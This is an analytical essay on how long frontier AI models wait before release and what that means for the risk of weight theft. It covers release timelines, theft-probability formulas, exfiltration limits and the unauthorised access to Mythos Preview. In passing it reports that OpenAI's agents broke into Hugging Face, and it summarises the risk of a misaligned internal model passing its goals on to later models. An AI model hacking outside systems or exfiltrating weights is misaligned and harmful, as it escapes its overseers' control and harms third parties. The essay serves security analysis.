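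The starting dates for GPT-4o, o1-preview, GPT-5 and three of the Claude models come from miclchen's list in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. An AI model compiled the list from developers' and testers' documents, and the editor only spot-checked it, so it may contain errors.

| Model | Starting point | End point | Length | Who gave the dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
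| GPT-2, largest version | Announcement, 14 February 2019 | Publication of the weights, 5 November 2019 | At least 264 days | Developer |
| GPT-4 | "Finished training", August 2022 | Public launch, 14 March 2023 | 195 to 225 days | Developer, though outsiders infer that this means pre-training |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Training, about January to April 2024 | Launch, June 2024 | About 2 to 5 months | Outsiders, from a remark by Anthropic's chief executive |
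| GPT-4o | First snapshots reach external testers, early March 2024 | Launch, 13 May 2024 | About 10 weeks | Developer, though outsiders worked out the interval |
| o1-preview | METR receives a checkpoint, 3 September 2024 | Launch, 12 September 2024 | At least 9 days | Tester for the start, developer for the end |
| o3 | Announcement, December 2024 | Release, April 2025 | About 4 months | Developer |
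| GPT-5 | METR receives a checkpoint, 10 July 2025 | Launch, 7 August 2025 | At least 28 days | Tester for the start, developer for the end |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK AI Security Institute receives an early snapshot, 22 September 2025 | Launch, 29 September 2025 | At least 7 days | Developer |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | UK AI Security Institute begins testing, 13 November 2025 | Launch, 24 November 2025 | At least 11 days | Developer |
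| Claude Opus 4.6 | Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, receives a checkpoint, 24 January 2026 | Launch, 5 February 2026 | At least 12 days | Developer |
| Claude Mythos Preview | First internal deployment, 24 February 2026 | Limited release, 7 April 2026 | 42 days, with no general availability | Developer |
| GPT-5.5 | Altman tells staff that initial development is complete, probably 24 March 2026 | Launch, 23 April 2026 | At least 30 days | Press report of a staff message for the start, developer for the end |
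| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI finds possible critical hacking ability, 7 August 2026 | Start of limited release, 3 September 2026 | At least 27 days | Developer |

The shortest entries are the least informative. Anthropic gave the UK's institute an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 a week before launch, but Anthropic must have had the snapshot for some time before that, and nobody outside the company knows how long. Training may also have continued after a checkpoint's date. OpenAI gave GPT-4o's testers snapshots from different stages of training, so the ten weeks are the period in which a thief could have stolen a working version, and the finished model waited less time than that for release.

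The 42-day window for Mythos Preview began when staff got an early version of the model. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations in its system card on a later, final snapshot. The window for that snapshot was shorter, but Anthropic has not published by how much.

The figure for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is even less precise. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that "Sonnet's training was conducted 9-12 months ago". Anthropic had launched the model about seven months earlier, in June 2024, which gives a window of two to five months. But it released an upgraded version under the same name in October 2024, and if he meant that version, the window was six to nine months. He also didn't say whether "training" included post-training.

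### GPT-5.5 and its false launch dates

The start of GPT-5.5's window is known only through a press report. In March 2026 The Information's *OpenAI CEO Shifts Responsibilities, Preps 'Spud' AI Model* reported that Altman had told staff "on Tuesday" that OpenAI had completed the initial development of its next major model, codenamed Spud. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly teases a "very strong" model internally*, which relays that report, says that OpenAI had finished pre-training and that Altman expected a "very strong model" in "a few weeks". "Initial development" most likely means pre-training, because OpenAI presumably still had post-training to do if it expected the model in a few weeks.

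OpenAI launched the model on 23 April, according to its *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026) confirms that GPT-5.5 was codenamed Spud. If the Tuesday when Altman spoke to staff was 24 March, as later web pages say, he spoke 30 days before the launch. Pre-training could have ended some time before he mentioned it, so 30 days is a minimum.

Outsiders had the model well before the launch. According to the list by miclchen, SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested two checkpoints from 2 to 9 April, so OpenAI had a version worth testing within about nine days of Altman's message. The Decoder's *OpenAI's leaked memo says new "Spud" model will make all its products "significantly better"* describes a memo in which Denise Dresser, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, cites early customer feedback on Spud. Axios reports that a group of Nvidia employees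 had tested the model for several weeks by the time it launched. If customer access began in early April, the time from Altman's message to limited release could have been less than two weeks. General release began on 23 April, when OpenAI opened the model to paying subscribers. Users of its programming interface got access a day later, after OpenAI added protections against hacking.

Several web pages give a different account. Autokaam's *2M-Token GPT-6 Torches Anthropic's Lead* calls Spud "GPT-6" and predicts a launch in May or June, after four to six weeks of safety evaluation. Argus Report describes a launch on 16 April, a week before the real one. Both also give 24 March as the date pre-training finished, but that is only the day Altman told staff that the work was complete. Anyone who relied on Argus Report would record a window of 23 days, based on a false end date and a start date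 that is less certain than it looks.

### o1, o3 and the ten months of secrecy

The longest window that people cite for a recent model is ten months, for OpenAI's o1, which was trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before it answers. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, a post on the blog of the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, Buck and Anders write that OpenAI kept o1 secret for that long. They explain in a footnote that "Q*" had existed since at least November 2023, and o1 came out in September 2024. Q* was the name by which people outside OpenAI first knew of its work on this kind of reasoning.

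The ten months are how long the line of research stayed private, and they don't show that OpenAI already had the weights of o1-preview, the version it launched, in November 2023. A thief that month might have found an early model trained with the new method, along with notes on the method that could have been worth more than the model. METR received a checkpoint of o1-preview nine days before launch, and OpenAI must have had it for longer. The window for the weights was therefore between nine days and about ten months. That range is too wide to support a claim about a trend, so the table gives the nine-day minimum.

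OpenAI announced o3, the next model in the series, in December 2024 and released it about four months later, in April 2025. OpenAI may have kept training the model in between, so the released version may not have had the same weights as the announced one. But during those four months, anyone considering a theft knew that OpenAI had a model with unusual abilities, and rivals could not buy access to it.

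OpenAI did something similar in the summer of 2025. Delaney and Acharya wrote that August that OpenAI had a model that had performed at gold-medal level on the world's most prestigious mathematics competition, and that the company would not release it for months. OpenAI launched GPT-5 the same month, so even on launch day, the model customers could buy was not OpenAI's best at mathematics.

### GPT-6 Astra

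OpenAI has not published a date for the end of Astra's training. *GPT 6*, a page on the website LifeArchitect.ai, puts the end of pre-training at about July 2026 but gives no source. The page also says reinforcement learning was paused from 14 to 28 August, which doesn't match OpenAI's account. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), posted on 18 August, describes the company's two-week pause in the past tense. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the run that the company restarted on 28 August was a different, larger one, for future versions of Astra. The July date may still be right, but the evidence for it is too weak to include it in the table.

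The first firm date is 7 August, when Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI had run internal evaluations and could not rule out that the model had critical hacking abilities. A version good enough to cause that concern therefore existed at least 27 days before OpenAI began the release on 3 September.

OpenAI says safety work took up part of that time. It paused some of Astra's training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Over "several weeks", it delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened protections. It has not said when it would otherwise have released Astra. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that OpenAI initially limited the model to businesses so they could fix vulnerabilities, and compares this with Anthropic's restrictions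 on Mythos.

### Whether developers now release models sooner

Buck and Anders believe that the wait before release has become shorter. They say it was roughly seven months for GPT-4 and ten for o1, but that companies now tend to deploy models "fairly quickly after they finish training and evaluations". They think this is largely because companies face more competition, and that OpenAI's lead has shrunk so much since ChatGPT came out that it probably can't hold back a leading model for seven months any more.

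These figures have different starting points. The seven months for GPT-4 begin at the end of pre-training and include all the post-training and testing that followed. A company that deploys quickly after finishing its evaluations might have spent half a year on them. So the description of current practice could be accurate even if the time from the end of pre-training to launch had not changed.

GPT-4 and GPT-5.5 are a better comparison, because both windows run from what appears to be the end of pre-training to a public launch. GPT-4's window lasted at least 195 days. If GPT-5.5's had lasted as long, OpenAI would have finished pre-training the model by about 10 October 2025, and Altman would have told staff about it more than five months later, in a message about what the company was doing next. That is hard to believe, so OpenAI very probably moved faster with GPT-5.5 than with GPT-4.

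This is good evidence about two models from one company, and the rest of the table adds little to it. The minimums of 28 days for GPT-5 and 27 for Astra are consistent with both short and long windows. For Anthropic, the table has a rough inference for 2024, some testing dates for 2025 and early 2026, and one internal deployment date, each with a different starting point. It has no entries for models launched in 2020 or 2021. o3 also fits poorly with a steady decline, since its four-month wait began after OpenAI had released o1-preview.

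Competition is a plausible cause of the shorter window, and GPT-5.5 came out one week after Anthropic launched its latest model. But OpenAI also had much more practice by then. In 2022 its researchers were still working out how to turn a base model into a good assistant, and they spent some of the window on problems they had solved by 2026. GPT-4's window may have been long mainly because it was an early product of its kind. If so, less competition would not by itself bring back seven-month waits.

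### The restricted launches of 2026

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, has the opposite concern. *Beware delaying public deployment*, written for AI Futures Notes about four months after Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview, argues that well-meant safety delays may be widening the gap between the models companies use internally and those the public can use. It gives three examples from 2026: Anthropic had withheld Mythos from the public for "4 months and counting", and the US government had delayed Claude Fable through export controls and restricted the public release of GPT-5.6.

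The post assumes that companies will use their internal models to build the next ones. If an internal model with bad goals takes over that work, it can pass those goals on, and a safety test just before public launch would come too late to prevent this. The post also argues that delaying launch keeps the public and policymakers from seeing what the technology can do, keeps outside safety researchers from benefiting from it, and concentrates power in the company that has it. The post therefore recommends that companies not delay public deployment unless they also slow development and internal use.

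The author acknowledges that delay probably reduces misuse in the short term, and that it keeps rivals from using a new model to speed up their own research or from training on its answers. The author calls this acceleration "plausibly the biggest downside" of public deployment, but tentatively guesses that the benefits are larger. The post's evidence on the length of the window is a list of three cases with no comparison to earlier years, so it shows that long delays happened but not that they had become more common.

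The two posts count Mythos differently. Buck and Anders's post is about what insiders know that outsiders don't. A footnote mentions Mythos as a partial exception, because Anthropic published evaluation results within weeks of internal deployment, which largely closed that gap. AI Futures Notes is about who can use a model, and does not count a release to selected partners as public deployment. For theft, access matters more than information, because a published description of a powerful model gives a rival no way to use it and may even help the rival decide what to steal.

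Restrictions like these were rare among publicly known models. thezvi's *Claude Mythos* calls Mythos the first model other than GPT-2 that its developer did not at first release for public use at all. That slightly overstates how much OpenAI withheld, since it published the smallest version of GPT-2 immediately. OpenAI was also taking a general precaution, while Anthropic was responding to abilities it had already tested.

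Both posts may be right. A developer under commercial pressure may launch an ordinary upgrade within weeks but hold back a model with dangerous abilities for months or indefinitely. The known cases from 2026 roughly fit this pattern. GPT-5.5 went on sale about a month after Altman's message, Mythos Preview never reached general availability, and Astra came out after several weeks of partial delay. An average across all launches would hide this difference, and developers held back the models a thief would most want.

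Buck and Anders expect the wait to grow again if one company gets far enough ahead to stop worrying about losing customers. Delaney and Acharya give a related reason: a company whose model speeds up research has little to gain by selling it to competitors. The delays of 2026 were mostly due to hacking ability and government action, so they are not evidence that commercial secrecy has returned, though all of these reasons could delay the same model.

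### What a list of launches leaves out

Developers choose which dates to publish. While describing a new safety check, Anthropic gave the date its staff began using Mythos Preview. Outsiders learned when GPT-5.5 reached a similar stage because a journalist found out what Altman had told staff. For most models, nobody has published or leaked a comparable date, so a list of known windows over-represents models whose developers wanted to explain their caution and models that attracted reporters.

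Official risk reports can be incomplete in the same way. When Anthropic published the system card for Mythos Preview, the most capable model in its latest Risk Report was still Claude Opus 4.6. Anyone using that report to find out which models Anthropic had on its servers would not have learned about Mythos Preview, the most valuable one to steal.

The table leaves out any model that its developer never announced. The public knows about the unnamed model that OpenAI deactivated only because, as Fortune (2026) reported, it played a key role in the Hugging Face attack. Nobody outside OpenAI can say when the company finished that model or how long the company used it.

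Leaving out one model can distort the average window. Suppose a company finishes ten models, launches nine of them after one month each, and keeps the tenth to itself for a year. A list of launches would omit the tenth and give an average of one month, but the average for all ten is 2.1 months. The ten models spent a combined 21 months unreleased, and the tenth accounts for 12 of them, or 57 per cent of the time in which a thief could have stolen an unreleased model.

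The windows for recent years are also likely to look shorter than they were. If a developer finished a model in June 2026 and releases it seven months later, the model can't appear on the list until January 2027. Until then, the list can include only the models from that month that had shorter windows. This would make the window appear to shrink even if developers' habits had not changed.

Survival analysis offers a partial remedy. These statistical methods were developed for problems such as medical trials in which some patients are still alive when the study ends. They let researchers estimate a typical window length from complete windows and minimums together, so models such as Mythos Preview still count. This would correct much of the bias from known models that remain unreleased, but not any bias from models that developers have kept secret.

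### Calendar time and capability

The window is how long a developer has a model before others can use it, and the capability gap is how much better that model is than what others can already use. If progress were steady, the gap would equal the rate of progress multiplied by the length of the window. A company that halved its windows while doubling its rate of progress would then be as far ahead of the public as before.

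Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which can be used to estimate roughly how much progress a window represents. Since January 2026, the best models with published weights have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months and 8 points, or about 2 points a month. Epoch likens the 8 points to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI launched eight and a half months apart, or about 1 point a month. At these rates, a one-month window would correspond to 1 to 2 points and a seven-month window to 7 to 14. The rates differ partly because the first follows the best closed model from any company and the second follows only OpenAI's models.

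Progress is not steady, though, and the largest gaps between internal and public models have come from sudden improvements. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026. Nineteen days later its staff began using Mythos Preview, which could do things that Opus 4.6 could not and which the company describes as a "striking leap" over it. The known part of the window for OpenAI's Astra was only 27 days, but OpenAI's tests found that Astra could turn software flaws into working attacks much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which was then on sale.

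The gap can also close before the window ends. It had mostly closed by August 2019, when the two Brown computer scientists published their replication of GPT-2, about two and a half months before OpenAI released its largest version.

Buck and Anders estimate that having a job at a frontier company is currently worth about as much to them as seeing two and a half months into the future. This covers everything that staff know about safety methods, research and company politics, so it isn't an estimate of the pre-release window. But they warn that two and a half months could contain far more progress if AI begins to speed up its own development. Stealing a model a given time before its release would then put the thief further ahead of the public than it does today.

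## How to measure theft exposure over time

Theft exposure combines the length of time before release, the hazard rate and the harm that a theft would do at each moment. Any of these can change while the others stay the same, so a model that waits seven months for release doesn't necessarily have seven times the exposure of one that waits a month. Better security lowers the hazard rate without shortening the wait. If a rival publishes an equally good model, a theft does less harm from then on, even if thieves keep trying just as hard.

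### The chance of a theft

To find the chance of theft over a whole window, divide the window into very short slices. The weights stay safe only if nobody steals them in any slice, so the chance of no theft is the product of the chances for all the slices. If the hazard rate is constant, that product approaches exp(−hT) as the slices get shorter. Here h is the hazard rate, T is the length of the window, and exp(x) means the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. The chance of theft is therefore:

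P = 1 − exp(−hT)

Suppose, as an invented example, that a company's model weights have a 10% chance of being stolen in a year. Setting P to 0.1 and T to one year gives a hazard rate of 0.105 per year. For one month, hT is 0.0088 and the chance of theft is about 0.9%. For seven months, hT is 0.061 and the chance is about 6.0%.

The seven-month chance of theft is 6.8 times the one-month chance. It is slightly less than seven times because the formula gives the chance of at least one theft, so a second theft adds nothing. The shortfall grows with the hazard rate. If the yearly chance were 90%, the chance would be 17% over one month and 74% over seven, about four times as high.

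Nobody has measured the real hazard rate, which would require knowing how many thefts have happened and how long developers have been at risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed theft of weights, but that doesn't show that the rate is low. If five developers each had an 18% chance of theft every year, there would still be about a one in twenty chance that none of them had a theft in three years. Any unnoticed thefts would make the true rate higher still.

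Forecasts don't provide a yearly rate of theft either. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 14 people put a 7% chance on someone confirming before 2027 that the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face took any OpenAI weights (*Will it be confirmed before 2027 that the "swarm" in the July*, 2026). That estimate covers a single incident, and it depends on whether the theft is confirmed as well as on whether it happened.

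AI 2027's *Security Forecast* says a company reaches a given security level if it has a 95% chance of stopping attackers of the matching RAND class who try to steal frontier weights in under two months. At a constant hazard rate, a 5% chance of theft every two months comes to 2.5% for one month, 16% for seven months and 26% for a year. A company could therefore meet the definition and still be more likely than not to lose its weights within three years, if attackers of that class kept trying throughout. These figures are the highest risks the definition allows, not estimates of how often theft happens.

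### Attackers who don't fit a constant rate

A constant hazard rate means theft is as likely on the first day of a window as on the last. If the rate changes, the formula still works with the sum of the daily rates in place of hT, so one dangerous week can add more risk than a quiet month. Defences also change the rate. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* reports that in August 2026 a senior OpenAI executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure. If the work succeeded, the hazard rate was lower that autumn than in the summer, regardless of which models the company held.

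A hacker who has broken into a company's network still has to find the weights, get read access to them and copy a very large file, so the hazard from that hacker starts near zero and rises. How high it gets depends partly on dwell time, the number of days an intruder is in a network before anyone detects them.

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) covers the break-ins that the Google-owned incident-response company investigated in 2025. The median dwell time, or how long an intruder went undetected, was 14 days, up from 11 a year earlier. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for North Korean IT workers, who take remote jobs under false identities. Intrusions that used BRICKSTORM, a hidden entry point that attackers install on network equipment, went undetected for 393 days on average. Standard security software doesn't run on much of that equipment. Many companies also keep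 activity logs for only 90 days, so by the time they find such an intruder, they may be unable to tell how the person got in or what they took.

These figures cover companies of all kinds, not just AI developers, and they exclude undetected intruders, so skilled spies may typically stay longer. In 34% of Mandiant's cases, the victim first heard about the break-in from an outsider, and in 14% from the attackers.

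When spies stay inside a company for a long time, the length of the window matters less than the formula suggests. Suppose spies break in at random times and each stays for 122 days. A spy will be inside at some point during a 30-day window if they broke in during the window or in the 122 days before it, a span of 152 days. For a seven-month window of 213 days, the span is 335 days. If break-ins are rare, a spy is only about 2.2 times as likely to be inside during the longer window. In many cases, the spy will have broken in before the developer finished the model.

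**Insiders who can act in a day.** An employee who can already read the weights doesn't need to break in or search for them. If that employee has agreed to steal the model as soon as it is ready, one day is enough, and a longer window adds no risk. If they haven't yet decided to steal it or been recruited, each extra month is another chance for either to happen, so a constant risk per month is a reasonable approximation.

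Outsiders know little about how common it is for people inside AI companies to steal secrets. In October 2026 federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer and charged him with hiding a recorder in an executive conference room. His lawyer pointed out that he was charged under a recording law, not with theft of trade secrets. Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies* quotes a security consultant as saying that catching one person "means there are half a dozen out there". That is only a rule of thumb, but it shows why we can't calculate a hazard rate from the number of known cases.

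A company can slow an insider down by requiring two people to approve access to the weights, as Anthropic said it did when it launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. A lone thief then has to recruit or deceive a colleague, which takes time and may alert someone.

Suppose a state's intelligence service starts work only when it hears that a model exists, and then needs three months to prepare. A one-month window would carry no risk from that service before release. A seven-month window would give it four months to attempt the theft. At the invented 10% yearly rate, the chance of theft would be about 3.5%, compared with 6.0% if the service had been trying from the start. The extra six months account for all of the pre-release risk from this kind of attacker. Keeping the model secret could reduce that risk by delaying the service's start.

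But an intelligence service is more likely to target a company than a particular model. Mint reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all warn their staff about outsiders seeking company secrets. A service with a standing interest in those secrets may have people or malware in place long before a given model exists, and news of a new model would then only change what the service looks for. The long-staying spy describes such a state better, and a short window protects against it much less than the three-month delay implies.

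### How limits on outgoing data use up time

Attackers can steal ordinary company data very quickly. Palo Alto Networks' *Adversaries leverage AI to accelerate attacks, exploiting identity weakness and enterprise complexity* (2026) reports that the fastest attacks went from first access to data theft in 72 minutes, four times as fast as a year before. If a capable intruder could steal frontier weights at the same speed, a one-month window before release would give them far more time than they needed.

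Developers can prevent a quick theft of the weights by limiting how much data may leave the systems that hold them. Suppose the weights file is four terabytes. A connection of one gigabit per second could transfer it in about nine hours. If a thief can send only 100 gigabytes a day without setting off an alarm, the transfer takes 40 days, and at 20 gigabytes a day it takes 200. The thief could shorten these times by storing each weight less precisely, which shrinks the file but makes the model somewhat worse.

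With the limit on outgoing data, copying the file takes 40 days, so a spy can't finish within a 30-day window, however long ago they broke in. In a seven-month window, a spy who stays for 122 days has time to finish before release if they break in during the 255 days that start 82 days before the window opens. Without the limit, the seven-month window was about twice as likely as the 30-day one to give the spy an opportunity.

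The same calculation shows how a limit and quick detection work together. If the limit is tight enough that copying takes 200 days, a spy who stays for the typical 122 days gets caught before finishing, even in a seven-month window. An intruder who stays as long as the average BRICKSTORM case would still have time to finish. A spy might also start with a checkpoint from before the window and have a usable model sooner.

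Anthropic introduced a limit of this kind with Claude Opus 4. The company monitors for unusually heavy outgoing traffic and can block it. In 2025 Anthropic called these controls "preliminary" and hoped eventually to set the limits so low that a thief who had broken into much of its network would still have great difficulty getting the weights out before someone noticed.

A developer can't set the limit on outgoing data to zero, because a model that people use has to send them answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) considers an attacker who has taken full control of the server that runs the model and tries to send the weights out through it. This is hard to do unnoticed because the weights are large and the server's traffic is mostly predictable, but users make a huge number of requests every day, which gives the attacker a lot of normal traffic to hide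 in. A model used only by staff produces less traffic, so a developer could set a tighter limit before release than after it.

Limits on network traffic also don't stop someone from carrying a storage drive out of the building. A drive that holds several terabytes fits in a pocket, so a company that limits network traffic but doesn't control its hardware slows down hackers without making the insider's day-long theft any harder.

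### How quickly stolen weights lose value

Exposure depends both on the chance of theft and on how much of an advantage a stolen frontier model gives the thief, which soon shrinks as other models catch up. The best evidence on how soon is Epoch AI's finding that the best open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) lag the best closed models by four months.

To get that figure, Epoch AI identified the highest-scoring open-weight model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, it then found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that open model, and averaged the gaps between the two dates. The test is lenient because an open model counts as having caught up even if its score is lower, as long as the difference could be due to chance. When Epoch required the open model's score to be strictly higher,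 the lag grew to six months.

A rough calculation also suggests that open models are more than four months behind closed ones. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so the 8-point gap between open and closed models is about seven months of progress. Epoch warns that its estimate of the gap may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, possibly because their developers work harder to raise public scores. Leading companies also don't always release their best models, so the true frontier may be further ahead.

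The lag has not been shrinking. Epoch AI estimated it at three months in an earlier analysis covering January 2023 to October 2025. The wait is longer for people who want to run a model on their own computer. Epoch AI found in 2025 that open models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year.

If the thief is another frontier company, the relevant measure is how long the stolen model stays ahead of every competitor. Epoch AI counted 17 leading models between February 2024 and June 2026, which typically led for about seven weeks before a better one came out. Some of the improvements were too small to be statistically significant, so meaningful leads lasted somewhat longer. Before that, GPT-4 led for 352 days. A thief who took its weights when OpenAI finished training them in August 2022 would have had a model that no rival beat for about eighteen months.

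### Exposure when the value fades

We can combine the chance of theft with the model's fading value by assuming that the harm from a theft halves every four months. Epoch's findings don't establish this rate, because Epoch measured when one model catches up with another, not what the older one is then worth. If an equally good free model made the stolen weights worthless, the harm would fall to zero at that point. If the free model is worse in ways that tests miss, or lacks an ability the thief wants, much more than half of the harm could remain.

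Let V be the harm from a theft on the day the window opens. After t months the harm is V × 2^(−t/4), which is half of V after four months and a quarter after eight. If the hazard rate is constant, exposure over the first T months is the rate multiplied by this harm, summed from the start to T:

Exposure = h × V × 5.77 × (1 − 2^(−T/4))

The number 5.77 is four divided by the natural logarithm of 2, and it comes from adding up a quantity that halves every four months. As T gets very large, the last bracket approaches 1, so the exposure over the model's whole life is h × V × 5.77. Dividing the exposure in the window by this total cancels h, V and 5.77, leaving the share that falls within the first T months:

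Share = 1 − 2^(−T/4)

For a one-month window, 2^(−1/4) is 0.841, so about 16% of the total exposure falls within the window. For a seven-month window, 2^(−7/4) is 0.297, so the share is about 70%. The seven-month window therefore has 4.4 times the exposure of the one-month window, though its chance of theft is 6.8 times as high. Exposure grows less than the chance of theft because a later theft does less harm. Releasing the model after one month doesn't remove the other 84% of the exposure, because the developer still has to store the weights.

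This calculation leaves out the possibility that someone has already stolen the weights by a given month, in which case a later theft would add little harm. Leaving this out makes little difference when the hazard rate is small. At the invented rate of 10% a year, including it changes the shares from 16% to 17% and from 70% to 72%.

The shares depend much more on how quickly the value fades:

| Time for harm to halve | Share of lifetime exposure in the first month | Share in the first seven months | Seven-month exposure, in months at full value |
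|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 29% | 91% | 2.6 |
| 4 months | 16% | 70% | 4.1 |
| 6 months | 11% | 55% | 4.8 |
| 12 months | 6% | 33% | 5.8 |

When value fades more slowly, a smaller share of the exposure falls in the window, but the amount in the window is larger. If harm halves every twelve months, the first seven months are equivalent to 5.8 months at full value, compared with 4.1 months if it halves every four. Comparisons between developers or models should therefore use the amounts, since a small share can go with a large risk.

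A smooth curve also leaves out what happens on launch day, when rivals can start paying for the model or copying its abilities. The NSA, CISA and FBI say in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) that six Chinese companies have extracted billions of tokens from US models since late 2024, and that this greatly shortens their development times. Stolen weights are worth less to a company that can get much of what it wants this way. Similarly, Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that a state such as Russia couldn't make money by selling access to a stolen model, because OpenAI has more chips and could charge less. He makes an exception for a model that is not yet public and offers the best performance for its price.

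### Why the value may fade more slowly

Epoch measures the time from a model's release until an equally good open model appears, but a thief may have the weights before release. If a developer holds a finished model for seven months and an equally good open model appears four months after release, a thief who took the weights when training ended will have had them for eleven months. A four-month halving time that starts when training ends is therefore probably too short for a model that is held for a long time before release.

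How long a stolen model gives the thief an advantage also depends on the models the thief already has. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, a podcast transcript from an organisation that gives career advice on global problems, says that China's best models score about as well as US models did six and a half months earlier. A Chinese developer that stole a new US model would be ahead of its own best work for roughly that long, even if US companies overtook the stolen model within weeks. Chinese developers publish many of their best models, so China's lag is closely related to the open-weight lag. The difference between the six-and-a-half-month lag for China and the four-month lag for open-weight models may partly reflect how strictly each comparison defines catching up.

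The value of a stolen model to a thief who wants to break into computers depends on how many software flaws remain to be found and fixed. The thief could use the flaws that a model such as Mythos Preview finds until software makers issued repairs and users installed them. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) estimates that attackers already begin exploiting a flaw seven days, on average, before a repair is available. Old systems that nobody updates could stay vulnerable for years, and the stolen model would remain useful against them long after better models were on sale.

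Defenders can make this value fall faster by using the same models to find and fix flaws first. In Newcomer's *For Startups Facing the AI Safety Uproar, Cybersecurity Looms Larger*, a company founder says many of the flaws AI tools are now helping to fix are in older systems. Once companies have repaired those, there will be fewer left to find. A thief with the weights can no longer use the flaws that Anthropic's partners have fixed with Mythos Preview, so the harm from a theft can fall even during a limited release.

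A stolen model would lose value most slowly if the thief used it to speed up AI research. If it helped a company build its own next model, that company would still be further ahead after the stolen model was obsolete. If the next model then helped build the one after it, the advantage could grow, and an early theft would do more harm than any curve based on test scores would predict.

A thief would need a lot of computing power to gain much from using a stolen model for research. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* reports that Liang Wenfeng, the head of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, told investors he needed 200,000 of Huawei's chips to train a frontier model but could get only 16,000. It also reports that OpenAI planned to run its automated research assistant on about eight times as much effective computing power as DeepSeek has in total. DeepSeek could run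 a stolen model, but it could not run nearly as many copies as OpenAI or test as many of their ideas. The same weights would be much more useful for research to a thief with large data centres of its own.

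## Breaches before release: weights, access and secrecy

Reporters use the word "leak" for three different events: someone copies a model's weights, someone uses the model without permission, or outsiders learn that the model exists. In spring 2026 the last two happened to Claude Mythos Preview, and the press called both leaks, though nobody reported a theft of its weights.

| What happened | What an adversary gains | Can the developer reverse it? |
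|---|---|---|
| Someone copies the weights | A model to run, change or pass on, given enough chips | No |
| Someone uses the model without permission | The model's answers, for as long as the access lasts | Partly: it can end the access but can't take back the answers |
| Outsiders learn that the model exists | A reason to look for it, and perhaps an idea of its abilities | No, though the information matters less once the developer announces the model |

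When Hugging Face investigated the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents, safeguards on closed models such as Claude Opus wrongly flagged its attempts to reverse-engineer the attack as an attack and blocked them, so the company used open-weight models, according to CBS News. An attacker who stole a closed model's weights would also avoid such blocks, unlike one who only had access to the model.

Some thieves, though, would gain more from access than from the weights. A few hobbyists probably couldn't run a model whose files take up terabytes, but with someone else's login they can use it on the developer's chips. A state with its own data centres would rather have the weights, because then nobody could log its requests or cut it off.

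### Unauthorised use of Mythos Preview

On 21 April 2026, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access to Mythos on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced it, and had been using it regularly. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) described the forum as a Discord channel for gathering intelligence about unreleased AI models. The group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group found the model by combining that person's access with information from an earlier leak at another company.

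Anthropic said it was investigating "a report claiming unauthorized access" through systems run by an outside contractor. It said it had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or spread beyond the contractor's. Anthropic said this at the start of its investigation, so it carries less weight than the findings of a finished inquiry would. But it fits the group's own account that its members used the model where it was already running and did not copy it.

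The group doesn't seem to have done any harm. It used the model regularly but "not for cybersecurity purposes", according to The Standard's *Anthropic's Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users* (2026). Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* says the members were building simple websites. Outsiders can't easily check these accounts, since Anthropic and its contractor would hold any record of the group's requests.

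The Next Web recounts that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to look for serious flaws overnight and had complete, working attacks by morning. An intruder with worse intentions could have done the same on the first night and kept the results after Anthropic closed the access. On the day of Bloomberg's report, Mozilla said it had used the model to find and repair 271 flaws in its Firefox browser. Anyone with access in the preceding two weeks might have found some of the same flaws before users had installed the repairs. Brief unauthorised use of a model this good at hacking can cause some of the same harm as theft of its weights, although the harm shrinks as companies repair the flaws.

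The group also claimed to have reached other unreleased Anthropic models. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* attributes this claim to Bloomberg's source, and Tech Brew attributes it to a member of the Discord server. Neither mentions proof like the demonstration the group gave for Mythos. If the claim is true, it matters more for the pre-release window than the Mythos access does, because the group reached Mythos on the first day of its limited release, when outside organisations were already supposed to have it. Access to models that no customer had would mean that outsiders were using them before release, and that a contractor's systems were already connected to them.

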